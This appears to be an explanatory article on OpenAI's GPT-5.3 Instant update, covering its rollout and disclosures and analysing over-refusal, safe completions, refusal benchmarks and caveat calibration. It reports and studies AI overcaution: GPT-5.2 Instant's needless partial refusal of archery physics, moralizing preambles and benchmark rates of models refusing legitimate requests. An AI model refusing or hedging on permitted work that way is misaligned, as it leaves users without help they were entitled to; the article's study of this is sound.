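# GPT-5.3 Instant: OpenAI's March 2026 update to ChatGPT's everyday model

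## What OpenAI released on March 3, 2026, and what an Instant model is

GPT-5.3 Instant is a language model that OpenAI released on March 3, 2026, as the everyday model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, which had been the everyday model since December 2025. Instant models are fast models for ordinary questions, unlike the slower Thinking and Pro models, which reason at length before they answer.

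OpenAI presented the release as a change in manner more than in ability. In its launch post, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), the company wrote that the update was about tone, relevance and conversational flow, which it called "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks" (fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models). It also promised fewer refusals of harmless requests, fewer caveats, more accurate answers, better use of web pages and stronger writing.

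These aims make the release hard to judge. OpenAI published percentages for accuracy, but for refusals, web answers, tone and writing it published four pairs of answers, each showing how GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant answered the same prompt. OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the commentary. The pairs are good evidence of the kind of change OpenAI intended, but they provide almost no evidence of how often that change occurs in use.

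### Instant, Thinking and Pro

In March 2026 a paying ChatGPT user could choose among three kinds of model. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated log of changes to the product, the company defines Instant as fast responses for everyday questions, Thinking as deeper reasoning for more complex tasks, and Pro as its most advanced reasoning. (Pro is also the name of a subscription plan, which at $100 or $200 a month costs far more than the $20 Plus plan. The plan and the model are different things.)

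A Thinking model works through the problem before answering, and ChatGPT can show the user a trace of that work while they wait. An Instant model usually starts answering right away. But Instant models since GPT-5.1 have done some "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

When a user selects Instant with automatic switching on, ChatGPT can also send sufficiently complex requests to the Thinking model. According to OpenAI's help page for a later version, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, these switches do not count toward the user's limit on Thinking messages, and ChatGPT may not show the reasoning trace when the reasoning is short, so a user can get a Thinking answer without noticing.

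Besides difficulty, OpenAI has used signs of acute distress as a reason to switch models. During 2025 its router, the software that makes the choice, sent conversations with such signs to reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, judged that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has not said whether the same routing applied under GPT-5.3 Instant. If it did, the Instant model's behavior with people in crisis matters more than the label "everyday questions" suggests.

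On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching from the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. Users on both plans got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu when they wanted reasoning. Assuming they outnumber users on the other plans, most ChatGPT users had no automatic switching by the time GPT-5.3 Instant arrived. OpenAI said it made the change to maximize choice. Gizmodo attributed it to cost cutting in the headline *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both reasons could be true.

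A hard question from a free user went to the Instant model unless the user redirected it to another model. Paying users also started with Instant when they let ChatGPT choose the model. A change to Instant therefore reaches more people than a change to any other model. OpenAI calls it ChatGPT's "most-used model" but has not published its share of conversations.

The three names were in use in the spring of 2026. In June, OpenAI renamed the levels of Thinking "Medium", "High" and "Extra High" and kept the name Instant for the fast option.

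### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3

The line begins with GPT-5, which OpenAI started rolling out on August 7, 2025. It replaced a menu of separately named models with what OpenAI called a single auto-switching system. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, free users could initially send ten messages every five hours before a smaller model took over, plus one Thinking message a day.

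GPT-5.1 followed on November 12, with an Instant model that OpenAI described as more conversational. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. OpenAI advertised its Instant model as better at looking things up, explaining procedures, technical writing and translation. The company adjusted that model's tone twice in early 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant was the fourth everyday model in just under seven months.

| Everyday model | Release in ChatGPT | End of service in ChatGPT |
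|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 12, 2025 | March 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 11, 2025 | June 12, 2026 (planned for June 3) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it as the default on May 5, 2026; paying users could keep it for three more months |

GPT-5.3 Instant is easy to confuse with GPT-5.3-Codex because they share a version number. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, for long programming jobs in which it runs tools and edits files on its own. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was built from OpenAI's line of coding models, and OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology, a rating that brings extra safeguards. The first Instant model to get that rating was GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Test results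 for GPT-5.3-Codex therefore can't be used to judge GPT-5.3 Instant.

Only the Instant model moved to 5.3 on launch day, so ChatGPT briefly paired GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Thinking. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was working on bringing Thinking and Pro up to 5.3 "soon", but on March 5 OpenAI skipped that version for both and released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro.

GPT-5.3 Instant stayed the default for ordinary conversation, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking* noted at the time, and OpenAI never made a GPT-5.4 Instant. ChatGPT's model menu was confusing after a redesign in mid-March because it offered a version called "Latest", which The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* identified as 5.4, while the newest Instant model was still 5.3.

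### Who got the model, and when

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant was available "starting today to all users in ChatGPT", and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets GPT-5.3 Instant Update With Less 'Cringe,' Fewer Hallucinations* (2026) reported the same day that all users had it. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026), published March 5 on the company's teaching site, OpenAI Academy, lists the model as available on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, with "additional tiers shortly after". The list omits Free and Go.

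The two pages seem to differ only because the rollout took several days. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's Help Center as it stood in March, reported that GPT-5.3 was the default for logged-in users and that the Instant model would reach accounts "over the next few days". Everyone was due to get the model, but some free users may have waited until after March 5, so both pages are roughly right. By May, all users clearly had it, since OpenAI then described GPT-5.5 Instant as replacing GPT-5.3 Instant "for all ChatGPT users". The launch post is therefore the better guide to who got the model, while the Academy page shows at most the order in which they got it.

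Workspaces on the Enterprise plan (for large companies) and the Edu plan (for schools and universities) were an exception. OpenAI left GPT-5.3 Instant off in them until an administrator turned on a setting for early access to new models. This was routine, as OpenAI had held back GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same way. OpenAI explains on the Academy page that the early-access period typically ends about seven days after a launch, when members of the workspace see the new model whether or not the setting is on. That fits the Enterprise log, which shows that on March 11, eight days after the launch, OpenAI moved old GPT-5.1 conversations in these workspaces to GPT-5.3 Instant.

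OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT for all users on March 11, exactly 90 days after its successor came out. OpenAI generally keeps a replaced model for about that long. Under the same practice, GPT-5.2 Instant was due to be retired on June 3, and until then paying users could find it in a menu of legacy models. OpenAI instead retired it on June 12 and gave no reason for the delay. Free users did not have this menu, so they could not return to GPT-5.2 Instant if they preferred its conversational style.

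Even users who stayed with the default did not always get GPT-5.3 Instant. ChatGPT limits how many messages a user can send to the main model in a given period and switches to a smaller model once they reach the limit. Until April 9, the smaller model was GPT-5 Instant Mini, from the original GPT-5 generation. OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5.3 Instant Mini. Someone who complained in March that nothing had changed may have been over the limit.

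From the first day, developers could use the model under the name "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" through OpenAI's API, the interface by which other software sends text to a model and gets text back. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5.3 Chat*, explains that this name points to whichever snapshot of GPT-5.3 Instant ChatGPT is currently using. For many models OpenAI also offers dated snapshots, which let developers keep using a fixed version, but the page lists none for this model. OpenAI changed how GPT-5.3 Instant ends its answers on March 16, so anyone who tested the model under this name before and after that date was probably testing two different versions.

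The same page lists the few technical specifications OpenAI has published. The model accepts text and images and produces text. It can take in 128,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one) and write up to 16,384. OpenAI rates its speed as "Medium". The price is $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Customers cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples).

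### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI reports a model's safety tests at release in a document called a system card. It also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is three pages long. It contains scores for disallowed content and conversations about mental health, and results on a test of health advice. For safety measures, OpenAI mostly refers readers to the GPT-5.2 card because its approach was "largely the same". OpenAI also writes that the new model responds faster, but gives no figure.

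In the web edition of the card, OpenAI says that it revises its models continually and that the scores are for "the version shipped on 2/26/2026", five days before the public launch. It does not say who received that version, but it mentions checking safety during "online experimentation" before the launch, so some ChatGPT users were probably already talking to the model. The scores predate the March 16 adjustment.

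The Model Spec covers both safety and style. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's root rules first, followed by the system, the developer who builds on the model, the user, and finally default guidelines. No instruction in a conversation can override the root rules. The Spec also covers the default personality and how a model should decline requests. OpenAI revised it in September, October and December 2025 and next in August 2026, so GPT-5.3 Instant changed the model's behavior without a change to the published standard. This is consistent with the launch post, where OpenAI treats the earlier refusals as mistakes because GPT-5.2 Instant declined questions it should have been able to answer safely.

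OpenAI says very little about how it trained the model. It states that it used information publicly available on the internet, information it gets through partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It filters this material to maintain quality, reduce personal information, and keep out harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Nothing in this passage is specific to GPT-5.3 Instant. It opens with "Like OpenAI's other models", as does the corresponding passage in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

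OpenAI did not publish the model's size, the computing power it used, or the training method. It also did not say whether GPT-5.3 Instant is a new model or GPT-5.2 Instant with further training. GPT-5.3 Instant has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no built-in information about the world, of August 31, 2025, and OpenAI gave August 2025 for GPT-5.2 as well. The unchanged cutoff is consistent with OpenAI keeping the same base model and retraining its behavior, but a new model trained on data of the same age would have the same cutoff.

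The largest gap in OpenAI's account concerns user feedback. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects" this feedback and gave it as the only reason for the changes in tone and refusals. But it did not say what kind of feedback it collected, such as ratings, written complaints or comparisons between two answers, or how the feedback entered training. OpenAI described using feedback only in one of its two accuracy tests. It took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and counted how often the new model still got things wrong.

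## Unnecessary refusals and safety preambles

OpenAI listed refusals first among the changes in GPT-5.3 Instant. Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant could be "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI said the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and tones down moralizing preambles. An unnecessary refusal, or over-refusal, occurs when a model declines all or part of a request it could safely have answered.

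Refusals and preambles appear together in the launch post, but a refusal leaves the user without an answer, while a preamble only adds text to read before it.

### Four kinds of answer

A full refusal, such as the classic "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," gives the user none of what they asked for. In a partial refusal, the model does some of the task and withholds the rest.

A safe completion can look identical to an unnecessary partial refusal. In both, the model leaves something out, briefly explains why, and gives whatever related help it safely can. The response is an unnecessary partial refusal, however politely worded, if the omitted part was harmless rather than a violation of the safety policy.

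A preamble withholds nothing. It is text about limits, motives or feelings that comes before the answer, and the full answer follows.

Researchers often use finer scales. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five levels of severity. Level 1 is a direct answer. Level 2 covers hedging, limited help, and refusals that come with a useful alternative. Level 3 is a clear refusal that offers little other help. At level 4, the response is mostly refusal and cites policy. At level 5, the model refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user, or ends the conversation. The scale has no separate level for a lecture before a complete answer, which is one of the two problems OpenAI said it had fixed.

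### The archery example

OpenAI illustrated the change with one prompt, in which a user asks for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario".

GPT-5.2 Instant begins with "Yes" and offers help with the physics. In the same sentence it declines any calculation "aimed at accurately hitting a real target at long range", because such work could make a weapon more effective. It then lists five permitted kinds of help, including sample calculations with fictional numbers and a simulator for a game or story. The equations for range, height and flight time come after this list, along with a model of air resistance. The answer ends with a question about whether the request is for a game, a story, physics learning or real archery, and an offer to proceed with "a safe version" regardless.

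GPT-5.3 Instant also begins with "Yes", but goes straight to the information it needs: the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and speed, the distance, the wind, and whether to include air resistance. Launch angle, arrow drop and impact velocity are all on its list of things it could compute. It then works through an example without air resistance, where the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

with v the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. The range is greatest at 45°, where sin(2θ) equals 1. For an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second, which the model rounds to 91 meters per second, that gives

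91² / 9.81 = 8,281 / 9.81 ≈ 844 meters.

The model's figure of 845 meters is one meter too high, and the unrounded speed would give 852. Neither error matters, since the model adds, without giving a calculation, that air resistance limits real arrows to about 200 to 350 meters. It then offers to model a shot of 500 meters to 1 kilometer. The newer answer is more direct, but this offer is inconsistent with its own numbers, because 500 meters is well beyond the realistic maximum and the example arrow could not travel a kilometer even in a vacuum.

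OpenAI is too kind to GPT-5.2 Instant in saying that it "eventually answers the question" after a lengthy preamble. The older model's answer contains plenty of physics, arguably more than the new one's, but it refuses to give the angle needed to hit something at a given distance, which is what an archer would most likely want. It keeps to this restriction even at the end, where it offers to write a simulator only if the user accepts a framing of learning or fiction. The older answer therefore combines a partial refusal with a preamble announcing it. It has the form of a safe completion, with a reason and a list of alternatives, but the reason doesn't hold up.

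The formula the older model printed can be rearranged as sin(2θ) = gR / v². For a target 200 meters away and an arrow traveling at 91 meters per second, sin(2θ) is about 0.237, which gives a launch angle just under 7°. This ignores air resistance, but the model had supplied the equation for that too. Anyone able to use the answer could work out the part the model withheld, so the refusal inconvenienced users without protecting anyone.

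The closing question about purpose also comes close to violating OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), whose October 27 edition says that a model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. GPT-5.2 Instant arguably follows the letter of this rule, since it offers some help whatever the user replies. GPT-5.3 Instant ends with a similar question, "Realistic or fictional scenario?", but the reply would plausibly affect which physics to use.

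### Why models refuse harmless requests

Unnecessary refusals come partly from a model's training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on safety examples that contained only a refusal, only the reasons for not helping, or both. It then measured how often each version answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

In one test, the model answered 48% of the harmless prompts after training on 256 bare refusal statements, but only 16% after training on 2,048. Versions trained on reasons alone answered between 70% and 75%, regardless of the number of examples. All versions complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts, so the extra refusals added almost no safety. The model seems to have learned a habit of refusing from the refusal statements, and from the reasons something closer to the actual boundary between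 harmful and harmless prompts.

Safety scores can reinforce that habit. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, correctly labels a needless refusal as safe and so misses the fault. A developer who trains against such scores alone will tend to get a model that refuses too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, found that models with higher safety scores, meaning they refused more harmful prompts, also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was strong, at 0.836 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The results from *Refuse without Refusal* suggest that this link comes from how developers usually train models, and that they could weaken it.

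Wording can also affect whether a model refuses. A programmer who asks how to "kill a process" wants to stop a program, but the request shares a word with violent ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews earlier research and describes refusal as a decision that is sensitive to surface phrasing and that models encode separately from their internal assessment of harm. If that is right, a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The archery answer is consistent with a response to surface cues, since its stated reason concerns weapons, but a single answer can't establish the cause.

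Alarming vocabulary doesn't fully explain unnecessary refusals, however. In SSP-Bench, harmless questions about hate and discrimination drew refusals 16.3% of the time on average, and those about sensitive historical or political topics 13.3%. The figure for illegal activities was only 3.3%, even though crime might seem the topic most likely to set off a false alarm.

Models also refuse unnecessarily because they can't always tell what a user intends, a problem that better training data can't fully remove. Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same information serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the text often doesn't reveal which the user has in mind. If a developer penalizes a harmful answer far more heavily than a needless refusal, the model will do best in training by refusing whenever it is unsure.

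### From refusal to safe completion

The Model Spec that OpenAI introduced in May 2024 listed "Assume best intentions" as a default behavior. But OpenAI's safety training still taught models to either comply fully with a prompt or refuse it.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, showed that this choice could depend on how a request was worded. The researchers asked o3, an earlier reasoning model, for the electrical details needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording sounded more like a plan to do it. Both requests sought the same information, so at least one of the responses had to be wrong.

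The researchers' alternative is to judge the answer instead of the prompt. Each category of risk, such as illicit behavior or private data, has a written specification of what an answer may contain. In the first stage of training, they give a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant specification and tell it to consult the specification. They record its reasoning and answer, and a second model filters out unsafe examples. They then train the new model on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompts, so it learns to recall the rules itself. The examples teach it to answer directly, give a safe completion that stays general, or refuse and point to alternatives.

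The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. The score is

r = h × s

where s measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Take a request for dangerous instructions, with numbers invented for illustration. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal with perfect safety and a helpfulness of 0.1 earns 0.1. A general explanation with good alternatives might earn 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for something useful that it can safely provide.

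OpenAI changed its policy along with the training. The old rules on illicit behavior called for a refusal whenever a prompt resembled a request for "advice or instructions." The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, a model may now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not working instructions. The model should still refuse if a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

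Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Another model graded the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The version with safe completions gained more than a full point on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a safe alternative scores more. On benign and dual-use prompts the gains were significant but small. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and gave the two similar safety ratings (0.90 against 0.87).

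These results make a good case for safe completions, but a weaker case that they fix over-refusal. Helpfulness improved most on requests that the model was right not to fulfill, and only a little on harmless requests, which are the ones over-refusal affects. The published comparison of finished products also covers only reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, although OpenAI's companion post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, says GPT-5's chat models got the new training too.

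OpenAI updated its public standard, the Model Spec, on September 12, 2025, changing the refusal style to safe completion. Under the October edition, a model that can't fully answer should briefly explain why and then help as much as is permitted. It should often just decline when the user has made an illicit purpose explicit, and it should never preach or comment on itself. The next revision, in December, mainly added rules for teenage users, so these instructions probably still applied when GPT-5.3 Instant came out.

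Some researchers outside OpenAI leave the model's decision to answer or refuse unchanged and improve the response that follows. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the response toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

Safe completion may help explain the archery answer. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks prompt declines the detailed calculation, gives a reason, and lists what the model "can still help safely" with. GPT-5.2 Instant's archery answer has the same parts. The formula suggests that when a direct answer seems likely to score badly on safety, a model does better by offering alternatives. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a risky one, the same training produces a partial refusal with a long list of alternatives. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. If it is right, safe completions make a misjudgment less frustrating but don't make the judgment more accurate,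 so GPT-5.3 Instant needed to get better at recognizing which requests are risky. That would fit OpenAI's statement that its overall safety approach had barely changed since GPT-5.2.

### How researchers count needless refusals

The classic test for unnecessary refusals is XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes. It includes both kinds because, as *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, a model that reacts only to keywords will treat them alike, while one that understands the request should answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones. Researchers therefore report a refusal rate for each kind. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

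OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, covers ten sensitive categories. Its grader labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 OR-Bench prompts and counted both kinds of refusal toward the refusal rate.

In August 2026, Jordan sent 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from published over-refusal tests, to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused so few of the prompts from the classic tests that those tests could barely distinguish between them. SSP-Bench generates new prompts instead of reusing a fixed list. Its ranking of models matched OR-Bench's fairly well (a correlation of 0.779) but had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's. A good XSTest score in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a model rarely over-refuses.

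Models still refuse specialist requests at high rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk, including some written to be plainly legitimate. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them but only 51.9% of the borderline prompts, whereas a model whose refusals tracked risk would refuse borderline prompts more often.

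Over-refusal also affects agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models on workplace scenarios. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

All these rates depend on what counts as a refusal. The simplest method searches for typical phrases such as "I can't help", but it can be very inaccurate. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) checked 324 training-data responses whose openings matched such phrases. Only 57 were real refusals, and about half of the false matches began with a hedge and then answered. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a phrase-based detector and a language model judge agreed barely more often than chance on whether replies to harmless prompts were refusals.

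Using a language model as the judge avoids some of this, but then the instructions to the judge matter. *SpecAlign* (2026) tells its judge not to count a substantive answer as a refusal, even if it includes minor caveats or safety notes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looks for any explicit statement that the model won't do all or part of the task, and ignores lectures and warnings that come without one. Applied to GPT-5.2 Instant's archery answer, the different rules would probably give these results:

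| Scoring rule | What it looks for | The older archery answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching, as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Typical refusal wording | Refusal |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | An explicit statement declining all or part of the task | Refusal |
| *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* | Severity from 1 to 5 | Level 2, a soft or partial refusal |
| *RefusalBench* | Full or partial compliance, indirect or direct refusal | Partial compliance, outside the main refusal rate |
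| *SpecAlign* | Whether the response is mainly an answer | Not a refusal |

The definition of a refusal can greatly change the reported rate. RefusalBench's overall refusal rate is 30.2% under its strict definition and 47.3% when partial compliance and empty responses also count.

An answer that doesn't refuse may still be of little use. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports "useful compliance", the share of responses that contain no unwarranted refusal and score at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. With one training method, an older Llama model avoided needless refusals on 80.5% of 200 test prompts but gave a useful answer to only 68.5%. This kind of measure comes closest to what OpenAI promised, which was fewer refusals and "more directly helpful answers", but preambles would still have to be counted separately.

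### The missing refusal rate

OpenAI has not published unnecessary refusal rates for GPT-5.2 Instant or GPT-5.3 Instant, whether on XSTest, OR-Bench or a test of its own. Its claim that the update "significantly reduces" these refusals therefore rests on the archery prompt and unpublished user feedback.

The system card measures answers that break OpenAI's policy, not unnecessary refusals. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor in some categories. This would happen if the model had simply become more willing to answer everything, but it could also happen if the model had better judgment and a few new weaknesses. Distinguishing between these explanations would require refusal rates on both harmless and harmful prompts, which XSTest was built to measure.

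No independent group appears to have published a refusal rate for GPT-5.3 Instant either. The closest result by name is for GPT-5.3-Codex, a separate programming model, which refused 13.3% of harmless prompts in Enmo Safety and 32.0% of those involving agent tasks. Refusal rates vary too widely among OpenAI's other models to estimate GPT-5.3 Instant's rate from them. On the legitimate biology prompts in RefusalBench, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%.

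OpenAI's advice to users suggests that the problem had not fully gone away. Two days after the launch, OpenAI published a sample prompt for the new model that includes the instruction "Don't add a preamble—start with the draft." The prompt also tells the model to offer "the closest safe alternative" if it can't do something directly. GPT-5.3 Instant probably refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 Instant, since OpenAI set out to achieve this and had user complaints to work from, but the size of the drop is unknown.

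### When the wording hides the purpose

A refusal is unnecessary if the model "could safely" have answered. The archery case is easy to judge because the mathematics is in any introductory physics textbook and nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone would be hurt. Other requests are harder because the model has only the text to go on, and its response has to suit everyone who might send it.

Someone who claims to run a small shop might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a thief could send the same message. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for the model to list common methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out, and counts "I can't help with that" as a violation. OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse such answers and treats that misuse as a matter for its usage policies. A full refusal would be unnecessary, but leaving out the working details is justified,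 because shopkeepers can recognize a method without them and thieves would gain the most from them.

The fireworks prompt is a harder case. A licensed technician could have a good reason to ask for the current and wiring, and would find GPT-5's refusal to calculate them a nuisance. But the missing numbers are the part that would help someone build a dangerous device, and a technician can get them from the manufacturer's data sheet, as GPT-5 suggested. On balance this looks like a proper safe completion. It still inconveniences honest users, and would count as a failure in a refusal rate based only on their experience.

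By OpenAI's standard, whether a refusal is unnecessary depends on what the user has revealed as well as on what the answer contains. OpenAI wants its models to give the volume of "a spherical bomb" with a radius of 1 meter, since a mention of a bomb is no reason to refuse. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build it, the model should decline the same calculation. Anyone can look up the formula, but OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

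The most difficult example in the Model Spec comes from a user who writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent, and want to know where to buy a rope. Most rope purchases have nothing to do with suicide, and the user may be packing to move out. OpenAI nevertheless wants the model to respond to the possible risk to the user's life by expressing concern and suggesting they seek help. A reply that expresses sympathy and then names hardware stores is marked as a violation, and a model that had learned only to skip the preamble and answer the question would make this mistake. Unneeded concern would annoy the user for a moment, whereas answering a suicidal user's question could lead to a death.

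## Caveats that inform and caveats that do not

A model that agrees to answer can still add caveats, which are statements that limit or qualify the answer. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant would answer "without unnecessary caveats" but did not say how to recognize one. A simple test is whether removing the caveat would change what the reader should believe or do. If it would, the caveat is useful. Otherwise it only takes up space, and a model that keeps adding such caveats is over-caveating.

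The test concerns what the reader should do, whether or not they do it. A warning against mixing two drugs is useful even if the reader mixes them anyway.

### Hedges, disclaimers and referrals

A hedge, such as "probably", signals uncertainty about a claim. A role disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", describes the model. A referral directs the reader to a professional.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted disclaimers and referrals separately. The study gave 41 models 19 invented mental health cases, each written in three versions, from the viewpoints of a clinician, a caregiver and the person affected. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer about the model's qualifications. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

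The audit did not include GPT-5.3 Instant. The OpenAI models it did include, from GPT-5 onward, used a role disclaimer in at most 1% of their answers but recommended a professional in at least 96% of answers to patients and caregivers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. The update to GPT-5.3 Instant therefore probably had few role disclaimers to remove. The caveats that annoyed users were more likely hedges, referrals and explanations of safety limits like the one that opened the older archery answer.

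Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen while on lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A model might reply that an occasional dose is usually fine for a healthy adult, but that the combination can harm the kidneys, especially in someone who also takes a diuretic. The caveat about diuretics is informative because a reader who takes one should act differently. "I am not a doctor" tells nothing new to anyone who knows they are talking to a chatbot. "Ask your pharmacist" adds little unless the model explains that a pharmacist can check the reader's full list of medicines, which the model doesn't have.

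Someone injured in a fall in California generally has two years to sue, but a claim against a city usually has to begin with a written notice within six months. Without that caveat, a person who tripped on a broken city sidewalk could rely on the general rule and lose their case. "Deadlines vary by state" would help a user who hadn't named a state, but it is padding for one who has named California, as is "this is not legal advice". A referral to a lawyer is worth including if the deadline is close, since courts rarely forgive late filings.

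The subject of a question is a poor guide to whether the answer needs a caveat. A pancake recipe needs almost none. But if the recipe is for slow-cooker chili made from dried kidney beans, the model should tell the reader to boil the beans first, because undercooked kidney beans are toxic and a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy the toxin.

Whether a caveat is informative also depends on the reader. A psychiatrist describing a patient gains little from advice to consult a psychiatrist. The models that Flathers and colleagues tested adjusted for this to some extent, recommending a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to everyone else. The audit also found many informative caveats. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (an addictive type of sedative) for generalized anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that it wasn't the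 first drug to try.

### Two opposite faults

OpenAI promised, in a single sentence, to reduce both caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", but it never defined the second phrase. It could mean stating doubtful claims as if they were certain. It could also mean making grand pronouncements, since OpenAI wrote of cutting "unnecessary proclamations" when it described the model's tone. Under the first meaning, the promise seems contradictory, because removing caveats would seem to make a model more declarative.

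It isn't contradictory, because a model can put its caveats in the wrong places. Calibration is the match between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 86 right, opening some answers with "I'm not sure, but" and stating the rest without a caveat. The numbers below are invented.

| Version | Hedged answers | Hedged and right | Flat answers | Flat and right | Flat and wrong |
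|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Better-calibrated model | 20 | 10 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Old model with every hedge deleted | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 14 |

The old model is right in 90% of its hedged answers but only 80% of its unhedged ones, so a reader has more reason to trust it when it hedges. The better-calibrated model also gets 86 answers right, but it hedges a third as often and makes half as many confident mistakes. Deleting every hedge from the old model's answers would also remove the needless caveats, but it would raise the number of confident mistakes from 8 to 14.

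Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. If a flat statement conveys 95% confidence and "I'm not sure" conveys 50%, the old model's error is

0.60 × |90 − 50| + 0.40 × |80 − 95| = 24 + 6 = 30 percentage points.

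The better-calibrated model's error is zero. Deleting every hedge gives an error of 9 points, which looks like a big improvement on 30 even though confident mistakes have nearly doubled. A calibration score can therefore improve when a model simply drops all its hedges. Checking whether a model has improved on both faults requires knowing how often its hedged answers are right and how often its unhedged answers are. OpenAI has published neither figure for any Instant model, and the hallucination rates in its launch post don't separate errors by how sure the model sounded.

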